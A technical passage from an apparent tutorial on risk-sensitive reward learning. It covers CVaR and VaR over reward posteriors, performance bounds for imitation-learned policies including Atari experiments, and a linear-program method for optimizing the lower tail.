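The expression is flat between 6 and 7 because exactly 20% of the probability lies below any threshold in that range. Both 6 and 7 are 20% quantiles. The definition of VaR above gives 7, but some software returns 6 or a value in between. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR, also called expected shortfall, is the same whichever quantile one uses. They also show that CVaR changes continuously with the tail fraction. Policy A's VaR, by contrast, jumps from −15 at a 9% tail fraction to 6 at 10%.

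Rockafellar and Uryasev's original proof assumed continuous distributions, and they covered discrete ones in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. For a finite list, the graph of the expression consists of straight segments that meet at the returns, so, as Javed and colleagues point out, an algorithm only has to try each hypothesis's return as $\sigma$. An optimizer can also search for the best $\sigma$ and the best policy together, which makes it possible to write the whole problem as a linear program.

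### What α means in different papers

The convention here follows Brown et al. and Javed et al., who write a 5% tail as $\alpha = 0.95$. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write the same tail as $\alpha = 0.05$ and divide by $\alpha$ in the formula. Acerbi and Tasche also use $\alpha$ for the tail but reverse the sign of the result, so a higher number means more risk. Rockafellar and Uryasev write $\beta = 0.95$ and use $\alpha$ for the VaR itself. They also measure losses instead of returns, so their formula has a minimum where the one above has a maximum.

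Confusing these conventions can change a decision. If someone enters 0.8 into software that expects the tail fraction, the software will average the worst 80% of policy A's returns instead of the worst 20%. The result is 5 instead of −4.5, which makes A appear as good as B.

### Combining the mean and the tail

A policy chosen only for its CVaR may perform poorly in ordinary circumstances. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They therefore maximize a soft-robust objective, a weighted sum of the mean and the CVaR:

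$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X].$$

The score is the mean at $\lambda = 1$ and the CVaR at $\lambda = 0$. At a 20% tail fraction, policy A scores $6\lambda - 4.5(1-\lambda) = 10.5\lambda - 4.5$ and policy B scores 5. The scores are equal at $\lambda = 9.5/10.5 \approx 0.905$, and A scores higher only above that value. The threshold is high because A's mean is only 1 higher than B's, while its CVaR is 9.5 lower.

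### CVaR as a worst-case average

CVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the hypotheses within a fixed limit. The adversary may raise each probability by a factor of at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the new probabilities $q_i$ must still add up to 1:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_q \sum_i q_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{1-\alpha},\quad \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

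At a 20% tail fraction the factor is 5, so each hypothesis in the example can go from 10% to at most 50%. The adversary lowers policy A's expected return the most by putting 50% on −15 and 50% on 6, which gives −4.5 again. Any other choice would move probability from these two returns to higher ones.

This dual form shows how CVaR differs from maxmin, which lets the adversary put all the probability on the worst hypothesis. In the first section, maxmin chose the detour because of a 0.01% chance of a harsh penalty for red. At a 5% tail fraction, the adversary can raise that chance to only 0.2%, so the shortcut has a CVaR of about −6.03 and remains better than the detour at −8.

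A hypothesis with zero probability never affects the CVaR, because its probability stays at zero whatever the factor. This includes every reward that the prior excludes and every reward that depends on a feature missing from the model. Sampling can also miss a hypothesis by chance, and one with a probability of 0.01% would be absent from a set of 2,000 independent samples about 82% of the time.

### Coherence and hedging

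Acerbi and Tasche show that CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies four conditions. In terms of returns, these are:

- If one policy's return is at least as high as another's under every hypothesis, so is its CVaR.
- Adding the same constant to the return under every hypothesis adds that constant to the CVaR.
- Multiplying every return by the same positive number multiplies the CVaR by that number.
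- The CVaR of the sum of two returns is at least the sum of their CVaRs.

The last condition follows from the dual form. An adversary who must use the same probabilities for both returns can't lower their total expected return any further than one who can choose different probabilities for each.

VaR satisfies the first three conditions but not the last. Acerbi and Tasche demonstrate this with two risky bonds that never default together, and the same thing can happen with policies. Suppose policy C has a return of −10 under one hypothesis with 4% probability and 0 under all the others. Policy D has a return of −10 under a different hypothesis with 4% probability and 0 otherwise. A third policy flips a coin at the start and then follows C or D, so its expected return is −5 under each of the two bad hypotheses. At a 5% tail fraction:

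| Policy | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | −8 |
| D | 0 | −8 |
| Coin flip between C and D | −5 | −5 |

The coin flip is a hedge. It makes a loss more likely but halves its size, and CVaR improves while VaR gets worse.

### Why VaR is hard to optimize

The table also suggests why VaR is hard to optimize. If an algorithm starts at C and gradually mixes in D, the VaR falls before it rises again, so the algorithm may never get from one good policy to the other. This cannot happen with CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture is at least the correspondingly weighted average of the separate CVaRs. Therefore, if no small change to a policy improves its CVaR, no other policy has a higher CVaR.

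Maximizing VaR also requires choosing which hypotheses to ignore. With 100 equally likely hypotheses and a 5% tail fraction, a policy may do arbitrarily badly under any five of them. There are about 75 million ways to pick those five, each with its own maxmin problem. Delage and Mannor (2010) studied such objectives in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Brown and colleagues cite them for the result that maximizing VaR is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size.

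VaR and CVaR are both simple to maximize when the posterior over the reward weights is Gaussian, because a policy's return is then normally distributed. At a 5% tail fraction, VaR is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean return, and CVaR is 2.06 below it. Sarykalin and colleagues report that their software can optimize VaR even for general distributions, in financial problems with thousands of variables and hundreds of thousands of scenarios.

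They also give a reason to prefer VaR. CVaR depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, which is often the least reliable part of a model, so a decision based on VaR may be better if the model gets that severity wrong. This objection is serious for reward posteriors, where the severity of the tail may come mostly from the prior, as it did in the red-floor example. But an engineer who uses VaR to avoid relying on the prior also loses any protection against a very harsh penalty if it is real.

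CVaR keeps the guarantee that VaR provides because CVaR is never higher than VaR. For example, a policy with a CVaR of 3 at a 5% tail fraction has a return of at least 3 with 95% posterior probability.

### Return, baseline regret and regret against the optimal policy

So far $X$ has been the absolute return, but VaR and CVaR also apply to the difference between a policy's return and a reference return. Baseline regret is the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same hypothesis. Regret against the optimal policy instead subtracts the best return achievable under that hypothesis. Higher values are better for both, despite the name "regret".

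Brown and colleagues compared absolute return with baseline regret on their grid of red and white cells, using 2,000 posterior samples and a 5% tail fraction. When they maximized the CVaR of absolute return, the policy took a shortcut through a red cell. Some sampled rewards penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a long detour through white cells had a low return under those rewards. When they maximized the CVaR of baseline regret, the policy avoided red entirely. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so a heavy penalty on white also lowered the demonstrator's return, which served as the baseline.

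The invented routes from the first section show the effect in numbers: the shortcut (three white cells and one red), the detour (eight white) and the demonstrator's own route from elsewhere (six white). This time there are two equally likely hypotheses about the costs, so at any tail fraction up to 50% the CVaR is simply the worse of two numbers:

| Measure | Route | White costs 1, red costs 8 | White costs 2, red costs 5 | CVaR |
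|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute return | Shortcut | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| Absolute return | Detour | −8 | −16 | −16 |
| Baseline regret | Shortcut | −5 | +1 | −5 |
| Baseline regret | Detour | −2 | −4 | −4 |
| Regret against the optimal policy | Shortcut | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Regret against the optimal policy | Detour | 0 | −5 | −5 |

The shortcut is better by absolute return and by regret against the optimal policy, and the detour is better by baseline regret.

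Absolute return makes sense when the reward has real units, such as the cost of repairing a machine. Baseline regret suits an engineer who has a competent demonstrator and wants to avoid doing much worse. It takes little computation, given the demonstrator's feature counts. But the comparison is only fair if the demonstrator faced a similar task, and here the demonstrator had a shorter route. Regret against the optimal policy avoids that problem by comparing routes from the same starting point, but it requires finding the best policy for every hypothesis. For a video game, that could mean thousands of full training runs.

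### Arbitrary offsets and scales

Adding a constant to every policy's return under one reward hypothesis, or multiplying those returns by a positive constant, does not change the ranking of policies under that hypothesis, but either can change a policy's CVaR because CVaR compares returns across hypotheses.

An offset in the returns under one hypothesis can change which route has the better CVaR. If every route's return is 10 lower under the hypothesis that red carries a penalty of 8, the shortcut and the detour have absolute returns of −21 and −18 there. These also become their CVaRs, so the detour is now better. Regret against the optimal policy does not change, because the best return also falls by 10. Baseline regret does not change either if the demonstrator's return falls by the same amount. It may not fall by the same amount if the demonstrator starts elsewhere, because the harmless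 reward terms from the first section add a constant that depends on the starting state and cancel only between policies with the same start.

Baseline regret still depends on the scale of the reward, even though it subtracts a reference. Suppose the first hypothesis sets the penalty at 0.5 for white and 4 for red, instead of 1 and 8. The routes keep the same ranking under this hypothesis, but their baseline regrets are halved. The CVaR of baseline regret becomes −2.5 for the shortcut and −4 for the detour, so the shortcut is now the better route. A noisy demonstrator's error rates determine the scale only if $\beta$ is known, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the likelihood unchanged.

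### What normalizing the weights fixes

A common remedy is to scale every reward weight vector to length 1, as Bayesian REX does. This prevents a hypothesis from dominating the tail just because all its weights were scaled up. It also limits the magnitude of every return to the length of the policy's feature-count vector. But it does not remove differences in constant offset between hypotheses, and the scale it imposes depends on how the engineer measured the features.

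In the invented case, normalizing the original weights changes the CVaR of baseline regret to −0.62 for the shortcut and −0.74 for the detour, so the shortcut is better. If the engineer had counted red floor in tenths of a cell, each weight on red would be a tenth as large, but the rewards would describe the same preferences. After normalization, however, the CVaRs would be −3.90 for the shortcut and −1.94 for the detour, so the detour would be better.

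Scaling each hypothesis so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1 would avoid this dependence on units, but it would also hide differences in how serious the hypotheses are. Suppose a car's sensors detect an object that is either an empty bag or a person. The worst outcome is a needless stop if it is a bag and a death if it is a person. Both would score 0 after scaling, which defeats the purpose of looking at the tail.

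If the person values something by a known amount, the engineer can use that as a common unit. In the invented case, the unit could be the effort of crossing one white cell. If the penalty for a white cell is fixed at 1, the penalty for a red cell is 8 under one hypothesis and 2.5 under the other, and the detour has the higher CVaR by all three measures. This result depends on the assumption that a white cell matters equally to the person under both hypotheses, which route choices alone cannot test.

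## Lower bounds on the performance of a given policy

An engineer with a finished policy needs to know how badly it might serve the person before anyone relies on it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the robot's possible loss of performance is too large, it can ask for more demonstrations before it touches a patient.

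Brown and colleagues call this problem high-confidence policy evaluation for imitation learning. Let $g(\pi, r)$ be a measure of performance, such as expected return, and let $r^*$ be the person's true reward. Given a policy $\pi$, the evidence $D$ and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the task is to compute a number $\hat g(\pi, D)$ such that

$$P\big(g(\pi, r^*) \ge \hat g(\pi, D)\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

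Bounding a new policy's performance is easier in ordinary reinforcement learning. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) starts from records of an old policy and the rewards it received. Since the old policy's action probabilities are known, an engineer can reweight its recorded returns by how much more or less likely the new policy is to take the same actions. In their 2019 workshop paper, Brown and Niekum point out that imitation learning usually provides neither the demonstrator's policy nor any rewards. The bound therefore has to be computed from the reward posterior.

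### From sampled rewards to a bound

Brown and Niekum's 2017 method bounds the policy loss, which is the regret against the optimal policy with its sign reversed. An upper limit on the loss is therefore a lower limit on performance. The method has four steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward weight vectors from the posterior by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, scaled so that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.
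2. For each sampled reward, find the best achievable return and subtract the return of the policy under evaluation.
3. Sort the $N$ losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report a loss slightly further up the list than the $\alpha$-quantile.

The extra distance in step 4 allows for the finite number of samples. Suppose the true $\alpha$-quantile of the loss over the posterior is $q$. Each independent sample falls below $q$ with probability $\alpha$, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The $j$-th smallest loss $Y_j$ is at least $q$ when no more than $j-1$ samples fall below $q$, which gives

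$$P(Y_j \ge q) = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\binom{N}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{N-i}.$$

The engineer picks the smallest $j$ that makes this probability at least 95%. In their grid experiments, Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 sampling steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every twentieth, which leaves about 495 samples. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the plain estimate is the 471st smallest loss, and the formula above raises it to the 479th. Brown and Niekum's normal approximation gives the 478th, for which the exact probability is 93.8%.

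The quantile level $\alpha$ sets how much of the posterior the bound must cover, while the 95% confidence accounts only for the random error from using a finite sample. The binomial formula assumes independent samples, so with MCMC the true sampling error can be larger.

### Tightness and accuracy in small tasks

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random 9-by-9 grids with eight types of terrain. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise. They drew a true reward at random for each grid, generated optimal demonstrations, and checked whether the bound exceeded the policy's true loss.

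They compared it with an earlier bound from Syed and Schapire (2008), which uses a Hoeffding inequality. Inequalities of this type limit how far an average over a given number of samples can stray from the true average. Here they limit the error in the demonstrator's estimated feature counts. Both bounds in the table apply to policies from Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm:

| Bound on policy loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
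|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% posterior quantile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| 99% posterior quantile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The Hoeffding-style values are uninformative here because they exceed 10, the most any policy can lose. Each cell's reward is one of the eight weights, any two weights differ by at most 1, and the discount factors sum to 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so it takes 204 demonstrations to get below 10. Brown and Niekum calculate that it takes 23,146 to reach 0.94, which their method reached with one.

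The 98% accuracy is good evidence that the computation works, but it is a weaker test of the assumptions. The true rewards were drawn from the same uniform distribution used as the prior, and the demonstrators were optimal, which nearly matched the behavior assumed in the likelihood. Under those conditions, a bound set at the exact 95% posterior quantile must hold in at least 95% of trials on average.

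A second experiment broke one assumption by making the demonstrator act at random 20% of the time. The bounds still held in nearly all trials when the reliability parameter satisfied $1 < \beta \le 10$, and they were tighter than an alternative worst-case bound. At $\beta = 50$ they often understated the loss, because the algorithm treated the demonstrator's mistakes as evidence about the reward.

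Brown and Niekum also evaluated policies they had made worse by changing the optimal policy's action to a suboptimal one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, the accuracy of the 90% and 95% quantiles fell as more actions were changed, but with nine demonstrations it stayed above 95% even for a policy that was wrong in more than three-quarters of the cells.

The worst-case alternative in these tests ignores the posterior. It assumes whichever reward makes the policy look worst, which means putting all the weight on the feature whose count differs most from the demonstrator's. This bound always held in the first grid experiment, but it was much looser. It also led to a poor choice in a driving simulation, where the only evidence was one demonstration that changed lanes at random for 100 steps while avoiding other cars:

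| Policy | Collisions | 95% posterior bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road but ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. Collisions take up few time steps even under the policy that seeks them, so they barely affect this bound. The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly because rewards that depend only on lanes don't explain why the demonstrator kept steering around cars.

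### Credible statements and frequentist guarantees

The probability in the problem definition can be Bayesian or frequentist. In a Bayesian credible statement, the evidence is fixed and the true reward is uncertain, so a 95% bound means that 95% of the posterior lies on rewards under which the policy does at least as well as the bound. A frequentist guarantee instead covers variation in the evidence for a fixed true reward. Whatever that reward is, the procedure gives a correct bound for at least 95% of the data sets it might receive.

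In the red-floor example, suppose the prior puts 96% probability on a red penalty of 3 and 4% on a penalty of 20, and the demonstrations don't distinguish the two. The shortcut's return is −6 under the first and −23 under the second, so the 95% credible bound is −6. If the penalty really is 20, this bound is wrong for every data set the demonstrator could have produced. A frequentist bound must be valid under that reward too, so it could not be −6.

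The methods of Thomas and colleagues and of Syed and Schapire are both frequentist, so neither needs a prior over rewards. Thomas and colleagues' method needs recorded rewards, while Syed and Schapire's needs many complete demonstrations and a reward that is linear in known features. Syed and Schapire's guarantee also compares the policy with the demonstrator, so it bounds the loss against the optimal policy only if the demonstrator is optimal.

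Brown and Niekum's bounds are Bayesian credible bounds, and they are tight in large part because they ignore rewards that the posterior makes improbable. They are correct on average over tasks whose true rewards follow the prior, as they did in the grid experiment. An engineer serving one person cannot rely on that average if the prior is badly wrong.

Researchers are still interested in non-Bayesian bounds for learned rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs ellipsoidal confidence sets for the reward parameters. The ellipsoid's shape depends on the total information gained over all rounds of data. If no round is informative about some direction in the parameters, the uncertainty in that direction remains visible, whereas a prior might have hidden it.

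### Deciding when demonstrations suffice

A bound on the loss can also tell a robot when to stop asking for help. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the policy loss by the loss of a policy that acts uniformly at random:

$$\frac{\rho^*(r) - \rho(\pi, r)}{\rho^*(r) - \rho(\pi_{\text{rand}}, r)},$$

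where $\rho^*(r)$ is the best achievable return under $r$. The result is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one no better than random. It doesn't change if someone rescales the reward or adds a constant to every return, so a person can ask for "at most 30% of the random policy's loss" without knowing the reward's units. After each demonstration, the robot computes the 95% quantile of this ratio over the posterior, with a binomial margin as above, and stops when the quantile falls below the person's threshold.

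Trinh and colleagues tested this rule in simulated grid, driving, lunar landing and lava-avoidance tasks. They compared it with stopping when the learned policy no longer changes and with stopping when the policy correctly predicts held-out demonstrations. In the grid and driving tasks, the bound led to almost no wrong decisions about when to stop and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations than the bound in those tasks but led to many more wrong decisions. A policy can stay the same just because the last few demonstrations were alike.

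For a threshold of 10% of the random policy's loss, they calculate that Abbeel and Ng's Hoeffding-style bound requires 1,624,056 demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's requires 3,654,126. Even at 50%, the bounds require 64,963 and 146,166 demonstrations, far more than anyone will give for a household task.

Checking the bound after every demonstration would normally weaken a frequentist guarantee, since each check is another chance to stop by mistake. A Bayesian credible bound doesn't need a correction for this, provided that the prior and the likelihood are right. If they are wrong, the robot may stop too early. In simulations, the false positive rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

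Eleven people also taught the simulated grid and driving tasks. They made mistakes in 14% of their demonstrations in the grid and 8% in driving. With the bound, teaching stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the grid's states, compared with 45% for the settled-policy rule and 64% for the held-out test. In driving, the figures were 25%, 69% and 60%. Participants rated the policies taught using the bound an average of 4.31 out of 5 in the grid and 4.15 in driving, higher than for either alternative, but the differences were not statistically significant. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulations at the same threshold, perhaps because they chose informative situations instead of random ones.

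The robot can also choose the states in which it requests demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues had it choose the state where the bound on its loss was highest, which reduced the number of states it needed by about 13%. In another variant, the robot stops collecting demonstrations when it is confident of beating an existing policy by a given percentage. Their formula divides the improvement by the existing policy's return, so as written it makes sense only if that return is positive.

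### Bounds for Atari policies

Since computing the loss is impractical for a video game, Brown and colleagues use Bayesian REX to bound the absolute return instead. They run the policy for 100 games, sum the 64 embedding features over each game, and average the sums to estimate the policy's feature counts $\mu(\pi)$. Multiplying a matrix $W$, whose rows are the sampled weight vectors, by this estimate gives the policy's return under each sample, $W\mu(\pi)$. They take the 5% quantile of these returns as the lower bound, with no margin for the finite number of samples or for errors in the estimated feature counts.

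To test the bounds, they trained agents on the true game score and saved four policies of increasing quality in each game, labelled A to D. They added a policy that never presses a button and, in some games, the policies they had trained on the posterior's mean or MAP reward. Each cell gives the 5% bound, followed by the true average score in brackets:

| Policy | Beam Rider | Breakout | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
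|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.9 (481) | 0.5 (1.9) | 48.2 (7.3) | 10.8 (339) | 20.6 (195) |
| B | 11.9 (703) | 3.7 (15.8) | 52.0 (26) | 24.1 (827) | 48.7 (436) |
| C | 24.9 (1,829) | 5.8 (27.7) | 135.8 (145) | 25.4 (872) | 63.6 (575) |
| D | 31.5 (2,587) | 6.2 (41.2) | 192.9 (200) | 25.3 (888) | 63.8 (598) |
| Trained on mean reward | – | – | 547.5 (497) | – | 171.7 (1,144) |
| Trained on MAP reward | – | −370.2 (401) | 113.3 (134) | – | 145.0 (928) |
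| Do nothing | −1,557.1 (0) | 1.0 (0) | −31.7 (0) | 842.5 (0) | 3.8 (0) |

The weight vectors have length 1, so the bounds are not in game points, and a bound of 31.5 in Beam Rider can't be checked against a policy's score of 2,587. The experiment can test whether the bounds rank policies correctly, but not whether a 95% bound holds 95% of the time. Testing that would require many tasks in which the true reward is on the same scale as the sampled rewards, as in the grid experiments.

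The order of A to D is right in every game except Seaquest, where C and D are narrowly reversed. This is less impressive than it looks, because better players usually survive longer. Ranking A to D by average game length would also give the right order in Beam Rider, Breakout and Seaquest, with a tie in Enduro and one reversal in Space Invaders.

### Policies that do nothing

Brown and colleagues noticed the link with game length and added the do-nothing policy to exploit it. In Beam Rider this policy survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. Its mean return over the posterior is 102.5, well above policy D's 57.6, so an engineer who looked only at the mean would choose it. But its bound of −1,557.1 is by far the lowest. Per step, the mean is about +0.001 and the 5% quantile is about −0.016. The sampled rewards for idling differ only slightly, with some positive and others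 negative, but these differences add up over nearly 100,000 steps.

The results on Breakout are mixed. The do-nothing policy, which never releases the ball, has a mean of 41.2, again higher than any of A to D. Its bound is only 1.0, which is below those of B, C and D but still above that of A, even though A hits a few bricks. The policy trained on the MAP reward scored 401 points, ten times as many as D, but received the lowest bound. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations, which never scored more than 32 points, left open the possibility that only the lower bricks should be hit.

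The bound of 1.0 also depends on when the game ends. This do-nothing game lasted 7,000 steps. If it had run to the emulator's limit, with reward accumulating at the same rate, the bound would have been about 14, higher than D's.

The bound fails in Seaquest, where doing nothing has a mean of 2,471.6 and a bound of 842.5, compared with 55.8 and 25.3 for D. Nearly all the sampled rewards assign some positive value to staying alive, so the lower tail reveals little disagreement about it. The prior may contribute, since it excludes every reward under which the worst demonstration has a negative return. In Enduro and Space Invaders, the do-nothing policy already has the lowest mean, so the bound was not needed to identify it as poor. Across the games, using the tail instead of the mean fully corrected the do-nothing policy's ranking in one and partly corrected it in another.

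The bound depends on the features as much as on the tail. In the 2019 version, Brown and Niekum used the same demonstrations but took the features from a network trained only on the preferences. In Breakout, that version gave a bound of −134.9 for doing nothing and 75.7 for its own MAP policy, so it ranked both correctly without further evidence. In Enduro, however, its best policy, which scored 570, had the lowest bound of the six tested.

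### Adding rankings

A person who sees a suspicious bound can watch the policy and judge how good it is. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added two games to the ranking, one played by the MAP policy, which they placed above all 12 demonstrations, and one in which the player did nothing, which they placed below them. When they ran the sampler again, the bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1 for the MAP policy and fell from 1.0 to −13.5 for doing nothing. The bounds for A to D became 0.3, 5.5, 12.1 and 17.1, so all six policies were in the right order.

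In Seaquest, adding one 3,000-step recording of the do-nothing policy to the rankings, in last place, lowered that policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2. The bounds for A, B, C and D changed to −0.5, 2.0, 2.1 and 1.5, which puts D below B and C even though it scores slightly higher than both. These corrections take little effort, but someone first had to think of the policy that exploits the reward. The tests also reuse the policies that supplied the new rankings, so they don't show whether the correction would work against a different exploit.

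### Human players

One of the researchers also recorded games played in deliberately odd ways. In Beam Rider, where each recording lasted 1,000 steps, the bound was 5.8 for playing well (score 1,092), 4.5 for playing badly (396), 2.4 for pretending to play while avoiding hits on enemies (176), and 0.8 for flying into enemy fire (0). In Enduro, a racing game, the bounds also followed the order of the scores, from −113.2 for good driving to −214.3 for ramming other cars. Game length cannot explain these results, because the recordings within each game were equally long.

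It did distort the results in Space Invaders, where the recordings had different lengths:

| Behaviour | Score | Bound, whole recording | Bound, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| Fires without dodging | 210 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| Flees without shooting | 0 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
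| Hides behind a shelter | 0 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| Fires but deliberately misses | 0 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| Seeks enemy fire | 0 | −13.2 | – |

Hiding came second over whole recordings, but when Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps, the three behaviours with the highest scores also had the highest bounds. An engineer can likewise compare any two policies over the same number of initial steps, although this misses real differences when surviving longer is part of the task.

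### Dropout and ensembles

Brown and colleagues repeated the Atari evaluation with their T-REX ensemble and their dropout network. Counting only policies A to D and the do-nothing policy, the results over the five games were:

| Method | Games with A to D in the right order | Games with doing nothing last |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 4 | 3 |
| Ensemble | 1 | 5 |
| Dropout | 5 | 2 |

None of the methods handled both tests well. Dropout ranked the ordinary policies perfectly, but in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest it gave the highest of the five bounds to doing nothing. In Seaquest that bound was 10,478.5, compared with 214.2 for D. The ensemble always ranked doing nothing last, but it also gave low bounds to good policies. In Beam Rider, for example, its bound for D was −304.0, below the −119.5 it gave the much weaker A.

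The three methods were not evaluated in quite the same way. The do-nothing games in Breakout ran for 99,994 steps with dropout and the ensemble, but 7,000 with Bayesian REX. Dropout and the ensemble also passed 100 separate games through each mask or network, instead of averaging the games first as Bayesian REX did, so their quantiles reflect both randomness in the game and uncertainty about the reward.

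### Choosing and improving policies with the bound

An excellent policy can have a low bound, as the Breakout result shows. Bajgar and colleagues found the same in their 2026 grid experiments. The policy that was optimal under the true reward scored poorly under the posterior, especially on CVaR at the 10% level, because it was not optimized to avoid states whose reward the demonstrations left uncertain.

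A higher bound doesn't guarantee a better policy. Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of three Beam Rider policies. One had learned to stay alive without scoring by moving between two lanes of enemy fire, and its bound was correctly the lowest, at 10.2. But the policy trained on the MAP reward had a higher bound than a policy trained on the true score (38.1 versus 19.5), even though it scored much lower (649 versus 2,135). The MAP policy had optimized a reward from the same posterior used to compute its bound.

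Brown and Niekum had already used a bound to improve a policy. On a small grid with red and white cells, they started from the policy that was best under the maximum-likelihood reward, which crossed some red cells. At each step, they tried changing the action in each state, one state at a time, and kept the change that most reduced the 99% bound on the loss. The search ended with a policy that avoided red. Such a search can stop too early, because VaR may have to get worse before it gets better. It also requires evaluating every trial change under all the sampled rewards.

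## Optimizing the lower tail exactly with a linear program

Brown and Niekum's search could stop before it found the best policy. For CVaR, an engineer can find the best policy exactly if the task has finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities. Brown and colleagues do this in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL). BROIL uses a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of variables subject to constraints on other weighted sums of those variables. Standard software solves such programs in time polynomial in their size.

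### Replacing the policy with occupancies

A policy's return is not linear in its action probabilities. The chance of reaching a cell three moves away, for example, depends on the product of three of them. BROIL therefore describes a policy by its occupancies. The occupancy $u(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The expected return is linear in these numbers:

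$$\rho(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,u(s,a) = r\cdot u.$$

Not every list of numbers describes a possible behaviour, since an agent can't visit a state more often than it arrives there. For every state $s$, the occupancies must satisfy

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a'), \qquad u \ge 0.$$

The left side counts the visits to $s$. The right side adds the probability of starting in $s$, written $p_0(s)$, to the discounted arrivals from all states. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancies of a stationary policy, meaning one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Normalizing the occupancies recovers that policy:

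$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{u(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} u(s,a')}.$$

If the occupancy in some cell is 3 for going left and 1 for going right, the agent goes left there 75% of the time. In a state that the policy never reaches, all the occupancies are zero and the formula is undefined. The choice of action there doesn't affect the expected return, so the solution gives a robot no guidance if an error in its map leads it into such a state.

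### Adding the tail

Suppose there are $N$ reward hypotheses $r_1,\dots,r_N$ with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_N$, usually posterior samples with probability $1/N$ each. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR contains the shortfall of each return below a threshold $\sigma$. The shortfall is zero above the threshold and rises in a straight line below it, so it is not linear overall. BROIL replaces it with one slack variable $z_i$ per hypothesis:

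$$\max_{u,\sigma,z}\;\; \lambda\sum_i p_i\,(r_i\cdot u) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad z_i \ge \sigma - r_i\cdot u,\quad z_i \ge 0,\quad \text{and the occupancy constraints above.}$$

The two constraints on $z_i$ require it to be at least the shortfall. A larger $z_i$ can only lower the objective, so the best solution sets it equal to the shortfall whenever its value affects the objective. The minus sign before the slack term is essential because the plus sign in the standard form in the paper's appendix would let the objective grow without limit as the $z_i$ increase.

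To optimize baseline regret instead of absolute return, the engineer estimates the demonstrator's return under each $r_i$ from the recorded demonstrations and subtracts it from $r_i\cdot u$.

### What randomizing achieves

In a small example, a robot finds an unlabelled jar on a workbench and can put it away or leave it. The person either wants a tidy bench or still needs the jar, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. The robot acts only once, so the occupancy constraints only require the occupancies of the two actions to add up to 1. At a 5% tail fraction, the CVaR is the lower of the expected returns under the two hypotheses.

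| Policy | Expected return if the person wants a tidy bench | Expected return if the person needs the jar | CVaR | Worst single outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always put it away | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always leave it | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Put it away 25% of the time | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the program's solution is to put the jar away 25% of the time, which gives a CVaR more than twice that of the better fixed choice. But if the person needs the jar, the robot still has a 25% chance of putting it away and getting a return of 0, which is lower than the worst outcome of always leaving the jar alone.

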